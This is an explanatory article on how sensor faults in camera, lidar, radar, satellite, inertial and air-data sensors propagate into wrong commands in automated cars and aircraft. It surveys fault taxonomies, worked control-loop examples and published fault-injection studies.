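# Sensor faults in self-driving vehicles and autonomous aircraft: how small ones cause failures and how engineers tolerate them

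## How automated vehicles and aircraft turn sensor readings into control commands

Automated cars and aircraft steer themselves for part or all of a journey. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own motion. Computers use these measurements to work out where the machine is and what is around it, then command actuators that move the steering, the brakes or the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers have no other way to observe the world, so if a lens cracks or ice blocks a probe, they keep calculating with whatever readings they receive.

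Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of these terms from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. An *error* is a gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A *failure* occurs when a system stops behaving as its designers intended. A cracked camera lens is a fault. If the computer then registers an empty road where a cyclist is riding, that is an error, and if the car does not brake, that is a failure. Many faults never lead to a failure. ISO 26262 covers only equipment malfunctions, not fog or glare, but perception researchers commonly call those faults too.

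### What the sensors measure

| Sensor | What it measures | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Light and colour | Recognising objects, lanes, signs and signals |
| Lidar | Distance and direction of surfaces, by laser | The three-dimensional shape of the scene; obstacle detection |
| Radar | Distance, direction and relative speed, by radio | Tracking other vehicles, also at long range and in bad weather |
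| Satellite navigation | Position on the Earth | Placing the vehicle on a map; correcting inertial estimates |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rotation | Attitude (which way the machine points and tilts), velocity, position |
| Pitot tube and static ports | Air pressure | Airspeed, altitude, vertical speed |
| Angle-of-attack vane | Direction of the airflow | Stall protection and stall warning |

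Cameras, lidar and radar provide partly overlapping information. A camera can distinguish a red light from a green one, but software has to infer distance from the geometry of the image. Lidar measures distance directly, usually by timing how long a pulse of light takes to return. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the surface is 30 metres away. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it works in the dark and through much of the rain, fog and dust that obscures a camera's view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes combining all three as indispensable to the company's driverless taxis, whereas Tesla's cars drive using only cameras.

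An aircraft's control system also needs measurements of the aircraft's motion through the air, because lift depends on that motion. *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the pilots' handbook published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how pressure readings provide them. A forward-facing pitot tube captures total pressure, and small holes in the side of the fuselage capture static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air. Subtracting static from total pressure gives the dynamic pressure produced by the aircraft's motion. At low speeds this equals ½ρv², where ρ is air density and v is airspeed, so it gives the airspeed. Static pressure alone gives altitude, and its rate of change gives vertical speed. Autopilots use these air data to follow a flight path and also, as the book chapter *Air-Data Systems* notes, to adjust the gain of their control loops, meaning how strongly they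 respond to a given deviation. The gain has to change with speed because the same control-surface deflection turns a fast aircraft much more sharply than a slow one.

### From a laser pulse to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence of steps that turns a car's sensor readings into control commands. The sequence might begin, for example, when a lidar pulse returns from the back of a van stopped 30 metres ahead.

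The sensor turns each echo into a point in space and collects many points in each sweep. Localisation combines satellite, inertial and wheel-speed readings with a map to locate the car. Perception turns raw data into objects, lanes and positions. It groups the points with the matching camera pixels into a single object, such as a stationary van in the car's lane. Localisation and perception together supply the *state estimate*, the system's current best guess of its own position, speed and attitude and of its surroundings. Prediction then forecasts where the van will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

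The braking command still depends on the lidar's original distance reading. If a van is 30 metres ahead, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs a steady deceleration of about 3.8 metres per second squared to stop in that distance. If the lidar measured the distance as 40 metres, the same calculation would give 2.8 metres per second squared, and the car would brake too gently.

One bad reading of that kind does little harm, because another follows a moment later and the plan changes. The car operates in a *closed loop*, meaning that each command changes what the sensors measure next. The loop corrects a brief error, but it cannot correct an offset in every reading, because the car then steers by the wrong distance all the way to the van. Tests on recorded data lack this loop. Waymo compares them to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does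 not react to the car. Such a test can therefore show that an output is wrong, but not where the car would have ended up.

### From a vane to the tail

The best public description of the equivalent path in an airliner comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigated an Airbus A330 that pitched down without any command from its pilots in 2008. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009) outlines the aircraft's systems, and the agency's final report describes them at length. Engineers wrote the A330's control laws by hand, and no part of the path was trained on data.

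A small vane on the forward fuselage swings to line up with the oncoming air. The aircraft uses the vane's position to derive the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the airflow. This angle is about 2 to 3 degrees in cruise. If it rises too far, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The vane's sensor sends two independent signals to a computer called an air data inertial reference unit. If the signals agree, the unit removes a fixed offset of 25 degrees, adjusts for the position of the flaps and slats, and sends out a corrected angle 16 times a second. Two more vanes feed two more units in the same way.

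Three primary flight control computers receive all three angle-of-attack readings and check them for validity and consistency. One computer acts as master and calculates the command. When the angle exceeds a threshold, the control law commands a nose-down movement, and hydraulic actuators move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The computers monitor how the elevators respond and adjust the command. As the nose drops, the airflow changes and the vanes that measure the angle swing to a new position. In everyday flight, the pilot or autopilot chooses where to go, and the same computers convert that choice into movements of the control surfaces.

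Two details in the ATSB's final report matter for any machine of this kind. First, nearly all of the air data are instantaneous, so a corrupted value does not affect the next one, but inertial data are cumulative. The inertial unit starts from a known position and keeps adding small changes, so an error carries over into all later values. Second, every value is sent with a status code. A unit that detects a fault in itself marks its output as invalid, and the other systems ignore it. If its self-tests miss the fault, it sends out wrong values marked as normal, and other parts of the aircraft have to catch this *silent fault*.

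### Modular and end-to-end systems

A car built as described above is a *modular system*, with separate stages for perception, planning and control. After an odd manoeuvre, an engineer can check whether the van was on the list of detected objects. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) names error propagation, in which mistakes in one stage carry into the next, as a main drawback of the design. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that each stage may discard information that a later one needs. For example, a planner that receives only "van, stationary" cannot check the original camera image.

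In an *end-to-end system*, one network, trained as a whole to drive well, maps sensor data directly to a path or a command. Tesla moved to this design in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Tesla also uses the term "end-to-end driving network" for version 15, which began reaching US customers in November 2026 (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026).

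Pure examples of either kind are becoming rarer. Guan and colleagues observe that most recent end-to-end systems still produce intermediate outputs, such as objects and occupied space, and count as end-to-end because developers train all the parts towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a mixture. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and more abstract features, a slower one interprets unusual scenes from camera images, and a decoder proposes trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reasonably argues that the popular contrast between a rule-based Waymo and a neural-network Tesla exaggerates the difference.

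Waymo calls the checking layer non-negotiable but gives no figure for how often it stops a bad plan. The company says the object lists make the check possible. If the layer doesn't detect objects itself, it would presumably overlook a van that was missing from the list.

### Brittleness

The components of a modular system can be hand-written or learned, and many modular cars have learned perception. For hand-written software, programmers specify the response to each kind of input and then verify that the code produces it. For a learned component, usually a neural network, training adjusts many numerical parameters until the outputs match a collection of examples closely enough.

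That procedure controls the network's output only on the training examples and on inputs much like them. A network can be accurate on an image yet produce almost any output when the image changes slightly in a way that never occurred in training, such as a faint haze or a shift in colour. This sensitivity to changes that a person would barely notice is called *brittleness*. The output may not reveal the error, because the network returns an answer for any input of the right format. If it also gives a confidence score, that score comes from the same fitted parameters and can be high when the answer is wrong.

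Guan and colleagues describe how errors compound in networks trained to imitate human drivers. Once the car strays from the path a human would have taken, it enters situations that are rare in the training data, and the network's outputs get worse until the car leaves the route or hits something. This can happen with every sensor working. A damaged sensor can also give the network unfamiliar input, even when the car is on the correct path.

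Nebot and Berrio Perez call hand-written rules "brittle" because no team can foresee every case in city traffic. They argue that networks trained on data from huge fleets cope better with novelty. That is plausible for odd pedestrians and roadworks, which a large fleet meets every day, but the argument is weaker for sensor faults, because well-maintained cars record few cracked lenses. Hand-written code can also respond badly to unexpected inputs, as the A330's did. But an engineer can read the code afterwards and find the threshold that let the bad value through, which is much harder with a network's parameters.

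### Where learned components are in use

Trained neural networks are now common in road vehicles but not in certified airliners. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes AI in airliners as still limited to supporting decisions. Regulators require developers to trace every software function to a documented requirement and to show how it behaves with invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. With a trained network, developers cannot point to a line of code that meets a given requirement.

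NASA and Boeing tested neural networks for flight control on a modified F-15 fighter from 1999 to 2009 (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*). In test flights from 2006 to 2008, a network that kept learning in flight adjusted the controls while the crew simulated damage. Pitch control improved when the simulated damage was structural. When the faults were in the control surfaces, the results ranged from slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other. Later refinements helped considerably, but NASA's next programme put much of its effort into working out how to verify such controllers.

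### Who is watching

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) sorts cars into six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, the system supports a driver who must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while engaged. A Level 3 car may still prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 car must reach a safe state by itself, but it only has to work within its *operational design domain*, the places, speeds and weather it was designed for. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

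The levels are based on who is responsible, which can differ a good deal from what the car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle an entire trip, and some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (TechSpot, 2026). It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver is the last defence against a faulty sensor, and the first warning of a silent fault may be the car's own behaviour. How well drivers catch such faults is in dispute. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US regulators investigating Teslas that ran red lights are asking whether the drivers had enough warning or time to respond.

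Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, with nobody at the wheel, in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The company can change their operating domain, and in November 2026 it withdrew the cars from all US freeways after a series of traffic incidents, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

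Like supervised cars, airliners have people on board who can take over. The A330's autopilot can disconnect automatically when the reference units' airspeed or altitude readings disagree, leaving the two pilots to fly the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do this. Emami and colleagues cite a scale of autonomy for uncrewed aircraft whose top level requires the aircraft to replan its own route in flight and compensate for most faults unaided.

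## Listing the faults each sensor can have

Engineers can test for a sensor fault, or design around it, only if they know it can happen, so they start by listing the possible faults. Two established methods help them do this. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), they follow the signal step by step and consider how each step could deviate from the plan. In a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they go through the parts of the sensor and consider how each could fail.

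Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, applied a HAZOP to lidar. They modelled the measurement as a set of locations: light sources, laser emitter, objects in the scene and receiver. Each location has parameters, such as an object's reflectance or transparency. Five experts paired the parameters with guide words ("no", "more", "less", "part of") and looked for a meaning in each pair. "No reflectance" describes a surface so dark that no light comes back and the object becomes invisible. "More transparency" describes a pane of glass, where the lidar measures the scenery behind it. The exercise is tedious, but it makes people consider cases they would otherwise miss, and it produced 136 lidar hazards. The team also tested some of these hazards in a laboratory and found significant artefacts at distances up to 2.2 metres, although the lidar's manual gave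 a minimum working distance of 1 metre.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, ran an FMEA on a car's front camera. They divided it into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, and listed how and why each part could fail and how the failure would affect the picture. An FMEA normally also ranks failures by risk, which combines probability and severity, but they left the ranking out because they had no reference data for credible ratings. Most of the published work has the same gap, so its lists are useful for identifying possible faults but poor for estimating how often they occur.

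### Malfunction or insufficiency

An FMEA mostly finds broken parts. A HAZOP also finds problems that arise when every part works, such as the lidar measuring straight through a window. Two international standards make roughly the same distinction. ISO 26262 covers equipment *malfunctions*, and ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers *insufficiencies*, in which a sensor works as built but is not good enough for the conditions.

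A lidar's poor performance in fog counts as an insufficiency. The lidar can fire its laser at full power, time the echoes correctly and pass every self-test, but the droplets scatter much of the light before it returns. Replacing the lidar would not help, whereas it would fix a malfunction such as an ageing laser. Engineers deal with malfunctions by estimating failure rates and adding self-tests or spare units. A second copy of the same sensor is little use against an insufficiency, so they need a better sensor, a different kind of sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

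Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by root cause into five categories:

- *Hardware* faults are damage, wear or electrical trouble inside the sensor.
- *Environmental* faults come from outside, for example from fog, mud or other vehicles' signals.
- *Calibration* faults are errors in the parameters that relate a reading to the world, such as the sensor's mounting angle.
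- *Software* faults occur in the sensor's own firmware, before any perception network receives the data.
- *Synergistic* faults are combinations, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture that condenses around the crack.

Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental faults mainly under ISO 21448. Synergistic faults can involve both standards, and the team accepts that some other faults, such as miscalibration through ageing, could fall under either.

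The team also released 94 software routines that imitate these faults in recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Of these, 34 imitate environmental faults, 26 hardware faults, 16 software faults, 9 calibration faults and 9 synergistic faults. Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels, which are informed guesses because the team has not yet calibrated them against measurements from damaged sensors.

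Possenti and colleagues conclude from their literature review that researchers have studied hardware, calibration and software faults far less than weather, and that public datasets of difficult driving have the same bias, but they give no count. The imbalance is plausible, because a team can study rain by waiting for a wet day, but to study a worn lidar bearing it has to find a damaged lidar or damage one itself. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has a more balanced list, attributing 7 of its 16 camera faults and 4 of its 8 lidar faults to the sensor itself. Radar hardware has had the least attention, with only three routines in the toolkit.

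### Cameras

Dirt and water on a camera lens show up in the image. Mud leaves a patch at the same place in every frame. A driver can wipe off the mud, but dirt between the inner lenses takes longer to remove and may need a specialist. Water blurs the image more than it blocks it. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes how droplets and condensation scatter and smear the light, so the image loses sharpness and local contrast but the overall layout of the scene remains visible.

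Glare from direct sun or a high beam can saturate the image sensor, which wipes out detail in the bright area. Light that reflects between the lens elements also produces flare, a row of coloured spots that can hide parts of the scene.

A dead pixel shows up as a fixed dark or bright dot. Ceccarelli and Secci expect that one will do little harm but that several are more likely to reduce accuracy. They also note that a lidar's laser can damage a camera's image sensor and leave bright lines across the picture, though they consider this very rare with current technology. The camera's last stage is the image processor, which reconstructs full colour from pixels that each record only red, green or blue. If that step fails, the picture comes out coarse and greenish, because the filter has twice as many green elements as red or blue ones. Tian and colleagues note that even when the camera is undamaged,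 a sunset can shift the whole image towards red and orange, which is a problem for software that reads traffic lights.

### Lidar

*Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application* (Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues at General Motors, 2023) reports that lidars fail more often than cameras and radars, and traces the failures through eight subsystems. A laser dims with age, which shortens the range. A photodetector loses sensitivity and grows noisier, so the lidar misses real objects and records points where there is nothing, which may make a car steer around an obstacle that does not exist. Friction in a worn scanning mechanism slows the sweep and can stop the beam from reaching the edges of the field of view. Heat worsens several of these problems, because a hot laser emits less light and a hot detector produces more noise.

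Tian and colleagues add *beam loss*, in which ageing reduces the number of working laser beams, and *crosstalk*, in which pulses from another vehicle's lidar enter the receiver. The lidar may time such a pulse as its own echo and place a point at a distance where no surface exists.

Fog, rain and snow remove distant points first. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, imitate this with a formula for the probability that a lidar return from distance d survives:

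P(d) = exp(−αd)

With α = 0.01 per metre, about 82% of returns survive at 20 metres, since exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. At 100 metres, only about 37% survive, since exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. If a pedestrian 100 metres away normally produces ten points, the lidar delivers fewer than four on average, and perception software may dismiss such a small group as noise. The team's model also adds false points close to the car, because droplets reflect some light straight back.

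In this formula α is a severity setting. Lambertenghi and colleagues adopted the shortcut because full physical models ran too slowly for a moving car. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, relates its attenuation coefficient to visibility through V ≈ ln(20)/α, so 0.06 per metre means a visibility of 50 metres and 0.018 means 165 metres. On that scale 0.01 would be fairly light fog, with a visibility of 300 metres. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, however, so Possenti and colleagues multiply the echo's strength by exp(−2σr), where σ is the attenuation coefficient and r the distance. With a coefficient of 0.01, an echo from 100 metres away has 14% of its clear-air strength. At that strength a lidar might still detect a reflective road sign but miss a dark coat. The survival formula leaves out such differences, so it is better suited to testing software than to predicting what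 a given lidar will detect.

### Radar

Fog barely affects radar. FogDrive explains that a 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, far larger than fog droplets of 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so the waves lose almost no energy to them. However, a film of water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

Radar's characteristic fault is the *ghost target*, a detected object that is not there. It appears when part of the signal bounces off a crash barrier or tunnel wall on its way to or from a real object, so the echo takes a longer route and arrives late. Signals from other vehicles' radars can also produce false targets if the software meant to suppress them fails.

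Misalignment is harder to notice. A knock to the bumper can turn the radar slightly, which shifts the measured direction of every target by the same angle. At 100 metres, an error of one degree moves a target's measured position about 1.7 metres sideways, roughly half the width of a lane, so the software may assign a stationary car to the wrong lane. The measured distances and speeds remain correct, and nothing inside the radar indicates a fault.

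### Satellite and inertial sensors

A satellite receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to compute its position. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos, Durães and Cunha, 2025) lists the ordinary sources of error: clocks, atmospheric delays, reflections and uncertainty about the satellites' orbits. It also describes two kinds of interference. *Jamming* overpowers the satellite signals with other radio transmissions, but a receiver that loses its satellites can at least report that it has no position. *Spoofing* sends imitation signals that cause the receiver to compute a false position, which may look normal.

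A small bias in an inertial unit can quickly grow into a large position error. Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. Software adds up acceleration to get speed and adds up speed to get position, so the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t² metres, which is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Satellite fixes normally correct the error long before then, so losing the satellite signal matters more the longer the loss lasts.

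### Air-data probes

Ice, water or an insect can block an aircraft's pitot tube. If the blockage seals both the front opening and the drain hole, the tube traps the total pressure at that moment. The static ports still work, so the computer keeps subtracting a correct static pressure from an outdated total pressure.

An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second just above sea level has a dynamic pressure of about 6,100 pascals. If it climbs 300 metres at the same speed with a sealed pitot tube, static pressure falls by about 3,550 pascals, so the computed dynamic pressure rises to nearly 9,700 pascals and the computed airspeed to 126 metres per second. If only the front opening is blocked, the trapped air escapes through the drain and the airspeed reading falls towards zero. Blocked static ports freeze the altitude reading and hold the vertical speed reading at zero. An angle-of-attack vane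 can also freeze in place, giving a believable cruise value until the aircraft manoeuvres.

### The shape of the error

Different causes can distort a reading in the same way, so engineers also classify errors by their shape over time. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, defines spikes, stuck values and drift in ways that also apply to vehicles. In the table, x(t) is the true value at time t.

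| Shape | What the sensor delivers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | x(t) + b, with b constant | Radar turned by a knock |
| Drift | x(t) + b(t), with b changing slowly | Lidar calibration that shifts with temperature |
| Spike | A brief jump far from x(t) | Electrical disturbance in an angle-of-attack signal |
| Stuck value | A constant s | Frozen vane; repeated camera frame |
| Dropout | Nothing | Broken lidar connector |
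| Delay | x(t − τ), the value from τ seconds ago | Overloaded radar processor |

An error's shape affects how hard it is to notice. A spike stands out from the readings around it, but a drift may be too slow to look odd. Possenti and colleagues call gradual calibration drift "particularly insidious" because the system keeps running while its sensors' readings slowly diverge. A stuck value can lie inside the normal range, and a frozen camera image looks right while the car is waiting at a red light.

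Delay is easy to overlook because every value was correct when it was measured. The toolkit can delay camera and lidar frames by up to 0.8 seconds. In that time a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 12 metres, so a stationary van that seems to be 30 metres ahead is only 18 metres away. Processing can also change the form of an error. For example, the constant accelerometer bias described above becomes a growing error in position.

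### Silent faults

Silent faults, such as the wrong values that an A330's reference unit may mark as normal, are the hardest to handle. Matos and colleagues, however, use "silent" for a complete loss of data, and Possenti and colleagues define "silent failure" in much the same way. Missing data are easier to handle because a simple timer can raise the alarm when no message arrives. A wrong value in the right format does not trigger this alarm. The software gives it the same weight as a correct value, and nothing prompts the vehicle to slow down, switch to another sensor or alert anybody.

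Silent faults may well be the usual case for cameras. Ceccarelli and Secci's summary of failures has 35 entries, one for each combination of failure, component and effect. The camera still delivers an image, though an altered one, in 27 entries and delivers none in the other 8. The summary doesn't include how often each failure occurs, but the entries suggest that a check for missing images would miss most of the listed failures.

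Lidar can diagnose more of its own faults. According to Chang and colleagues, voltage and current readings or diagnostic flags can reveal trouble in the laser, the photodetector and the power supply, and a temperature signal reveals overheating. For a worn scanner, misaligned optics or a leaking enclosure, they name only the point cloud as evidence, which is ambiguous because a lack of distant points can mean a failing lidar or an empty road. A loosening connector gives no sign while it still carries power, and then the whole sensor stops, which makes this a dropout rather than a silent fault.

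Calibration faults usually trigger no warning because the sensor itself still works. A tilted radar measures accurately in its own frame of reference, but the vehicle's record of where the radar points is wrong. No self-test inside the radar can find this error. Detecting it requires a separate source, such as a camera that places the same car in a different lane.

A working fault list records these properties for each fault. The sample below covers typical equipment, but whether a sensor reports a particular fault varies by model. A manufacturer would add how severe and how frequent each fault is, probably from its own repair records.

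| Sensor and cause | Symptom | Does the sensor flag it? | Function that loses its input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera: mud on the lens | Patch at a fixed place in every image | Usually not | Recognition of objects and lanes in that area |
| Camera: repeated frame | Scene stops changing | Not reliably | Recognition of objects and signals |
| Lidar: ageing laser | Shorter range | Often | Detection of distant obstacles |
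| Lidar: fog | Few distant points, clutter nearby | Usually not | Obstacle detection |
| Lidar: loose connector | Normal data, then none | Only after contact breaks | All lidar-based perception |
| Radar: tilted mounting | Every target off by the same angle | No | Assignment of vehicles to lanes |
| Satellite receiver: jamming | Position lost | Usually | Correction of inertial estimates |
| Satellite receiver: spoofing | Plausible but false position | Usually not | Placing the vehicle on the map |
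| Accelerometer: bias | Position error that grows with time | No | Position between satellite fixes |
| Pitot tube: sealed by ice | Airspeed reading that rises in a climb | Usually not | Speed control; gain of the control loops |

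## Tracing how a false reading becomes a wrong command

After listing the possible faults, an engineer has to work out how each one affects the steering, brakes or motors. The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. A heading that is wrong by one degree can put a car over its lane marking, while dozens of misplaced lidar points may leave the car's commands unchanged. Much of the effect depends on how long the error lasts and how the software uses the reading. The software may steer by it, add it up over time, compare it with a threshold or feed it to a trained network.

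### A steady bias

Suppose a car travels along a straight lane at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Let y be its distance to the left of the lane's centre in metres, and θ the angle between its heading and the lane in radians, positive when the car points left. A car that points left moves left, so y changes at the rate

y′ = vθ

The steering software reads y and θ and sets the yaw rate, the rate at which the car turns:

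θ′ = −0.0125y − 1.0θ

The first term turns the car towards the centre and the second straightens it out. With correct readings, a car that starts one metre off the centre and parallel to the lane is within 5 centimetres of the centre after ten seconds and never overshoots.

Now the heading reading develops a constant error of 1 degree, or 0.0175 radians, to the left. The software computes −0.0125y − 1.0(θ + 0.0175), so a car driving straight along the centre gets a command to turn right. It drifts right until its offset produces an equal command to the left. At that point it is no longer moving sideways, so θ = 0, and no longer turning, so

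0 = −0.0125y − 0.0175

which gives y = −1.4 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. This one crosses the line about four seconds after the fault appears and settles more than half a metre into the next lane. The loop is stable throughout. The y reading is correct and shows the offset all along, but the software balances it against a false heading.

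The standard remedy in control engineering is *integral action*, which adds a third term to the steering command, proportional to the running total of y over time. While the y reading differs from zero, the total and the steering keep changing, so the car can settle only where the reading is zero. If that reading is correct, the car settles at the centre of the lane, and the running total ends at the value that cancels the false heading.

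If y itself is wrong, integral action holds the car in the wrong place. If the y reading is 0.3 metres too far left, the car settles 0.3 metres to the right of the centre, where the reading is zero. It stays there, and the logged readings look like perfect lane-keeping.

One fault can easily corrupt both readings. If the software finds y by locating the lane in the camera image 20 metres ahead, a camera that has turned by 1 degree misplaces the lane by 0.35 metres. Integral action would then remove the error due to heading but leave the 0.35-metre error. To remove that too, the car needs a measurement of y that doesn't depend on that camera's angle.

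Braking has the same weakness. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car with a learned lidar detector and two hand-written controllers. The emergency brake acts when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) falls below 1.2 seconds. The cruise control keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car in front. They inserted errors into the list of detected objects, so the results describe the controllers' response and not the detector's own mistakes.

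When the list overstated distances by 20% on a highway, braking began half a second late on average, and the time to collision fell below 1 second in 18.7% of runs. Part of the delay comes from the emergency brake. At a constant closing speed, a true time to collision of 1.0 second reads as 1.2 seconds, so the brake acts 0.2 seconds late. The rest presumably comes from the cruise control, which also starts slowing later. When the list understated distances, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent.

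### A delay in the loop

Late readings can make a control loop unstable. Suppose a car is left of its lane's centre and steering back. If its readings arrive late, the software keeps steering right after the car has reached the centre, so the car overshoots, and the same happens on the other side. The swings die out if the delay is short but grow if it is long.

The limit for the car above follows from its equations. Combining them gives y″ = −y′ − 0.25y, and with readings that are τ seconds old this becomes

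y″(t) = −y′(t − τ) − 0.25y(t − τ)

Exactly at the limit, the car weaves from side to side at a constant width with some angular frequency ω. Two conditions then have to hold:

- The two sides of the equation must be equal in size, so ω⁴ = ω² + 0.0625. This gives ω ≈ 1.03 radians per second, or one full swing every 6.1 seconds.
- They must also be in step, so ωτ = arctan(ω/0.25) ≈ 1.33 radians. This gives τ ≈ 1.3 seconds.

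If the delay exceeds 1.3 seconds, the weaving grows until the car leaves its lane. The delays of up to 0.8 seconds in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit would leave this loop stable, though the car would wobble before it settled. But the 1.3-second limit applies to the total delay between the measurement and the movement of the wheels, including image processing, filtering and the steering motor.

Giving y more weight in the steering command shrinks the 1.4-metre offset, but the car then tolerates less delay. The table uses the same speed and weight on heading as before.

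| Weight on y | Offset caused by a 1-degree heading error | Delay at which the loop becomes unstable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0125 | 1.4 m | 1.3 s |
| 0.025 | 0.7 m | 1.0 s |
| 0.05 | 0.35 m | 0.7 s |

Delay is also easy to miss in testing. A car that is already centred on a straight road has nothing to correct, so old readings work as well as new ones. The fault appears only when the car has to respond to something, such as a gust or a bend. Software can correct for the delay by estimating how far the car has moved since each reading was taken, but only if the reading's time stamp is accurate.

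### Objects that come and go

A perception network usually gives each object a confidence score, and the software drops objects that score below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a parked car scores 0.55. If a slight haze lowers the score to 0.45 in some frames, the car will repeatedly disappear from the list of objects the planner receives and then reappear.

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) produced this effect with ordinary emergency lights. The team filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, with the Honda's red and blue lights off for the first half and flashing for the second. They then ran four widely used detection networks on the frames. The networks gave the car confidence scores above 0.9 while the lights were off, but the scores fluctuated once the lights were flashing, and three of the networks dropped below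 0.4 at times. One network's score for the car fell from 0.98 to 0.03 between two images. The flashes scatter light in the lens and change the balance of light and dark in each frame, and the effect is strongest at night.

Feldman and colleagues started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Their finding that learned detectors can flicker in this way is well supported, but it is unknown whether flicker contributed to any of those crashes. They had no access to Tesla's own networks and tested open-source ones on Tesla footage, and they note that investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road safety regulator did reply that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.

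Ganiuly and colleagues simulated flicker on a highway by making the car in front disappear from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds. The simulated car then hit it in 27.3% of runs, compared with none when the list was correct. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The delay can last longer than the disappearance because the software has lost the car's earlier track and treats it as a new object when it returns. The software then has to estimate the closing speed again, and the emergency brake depends on that speed.

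False objects had a milder effect. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. None of these runs ended in a collision with the phantom, but unnecessary hard braking raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Even short-lived false objects could make the car's control unstable.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because the baseline figures are not fully consistent. The emergency brake should act only when the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds, yet it acted in 6.1% of the fault-free runs, even though the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in any of them. The team also concludes that unstable detections harm the controllers more than position errors do. That is plausible, but it depends on the fault sizes compared. A gap of 0.4 seconds and a 20% error in distance are not obviously equivalent, and a larger distance error might have reversed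 the result.

### What damps an error

Many errors never change the vehicle's final commands. In *BRAUM*, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues studied this by running Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving cars, in a simulator. Over 30 days, they injected 14,196 errors into the outputs of 23 software modules and checked which errors changed the final commands. The errors imitated computer glitches, programming bugs and deliberate attacks, so the study is only indirect evidence about sensor faults.

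The results depended on where the error entered. About 80% of the errors in one of the last modules before the actuators changed the commands, as did 69% of those one step earlier, where a filter smooths the commands. None of the errors in object detection and tracking changed the commands, and neither did moving up to 80 points in the lidar data. Autoware discards any camera object that doesn't match a lidar object, which removes false camera objects. It then adds the raw lidar points to the map that the planner uses, so an object missing from the camera's detections may still appear there.

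However, Gan and colleagues defined "harmless" broadly, counting a module's output as corrupted only if it lay outside its normal range by more than three times the mean value. A small, lasting error like the one-degree heading bias could easily pass as harmless. The matching rule also discards a real pedestrian if only the camera has detected them. The raw lidar points can restore the pedestrian only if the lidar received an echo, which is less likely when the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat in fog.

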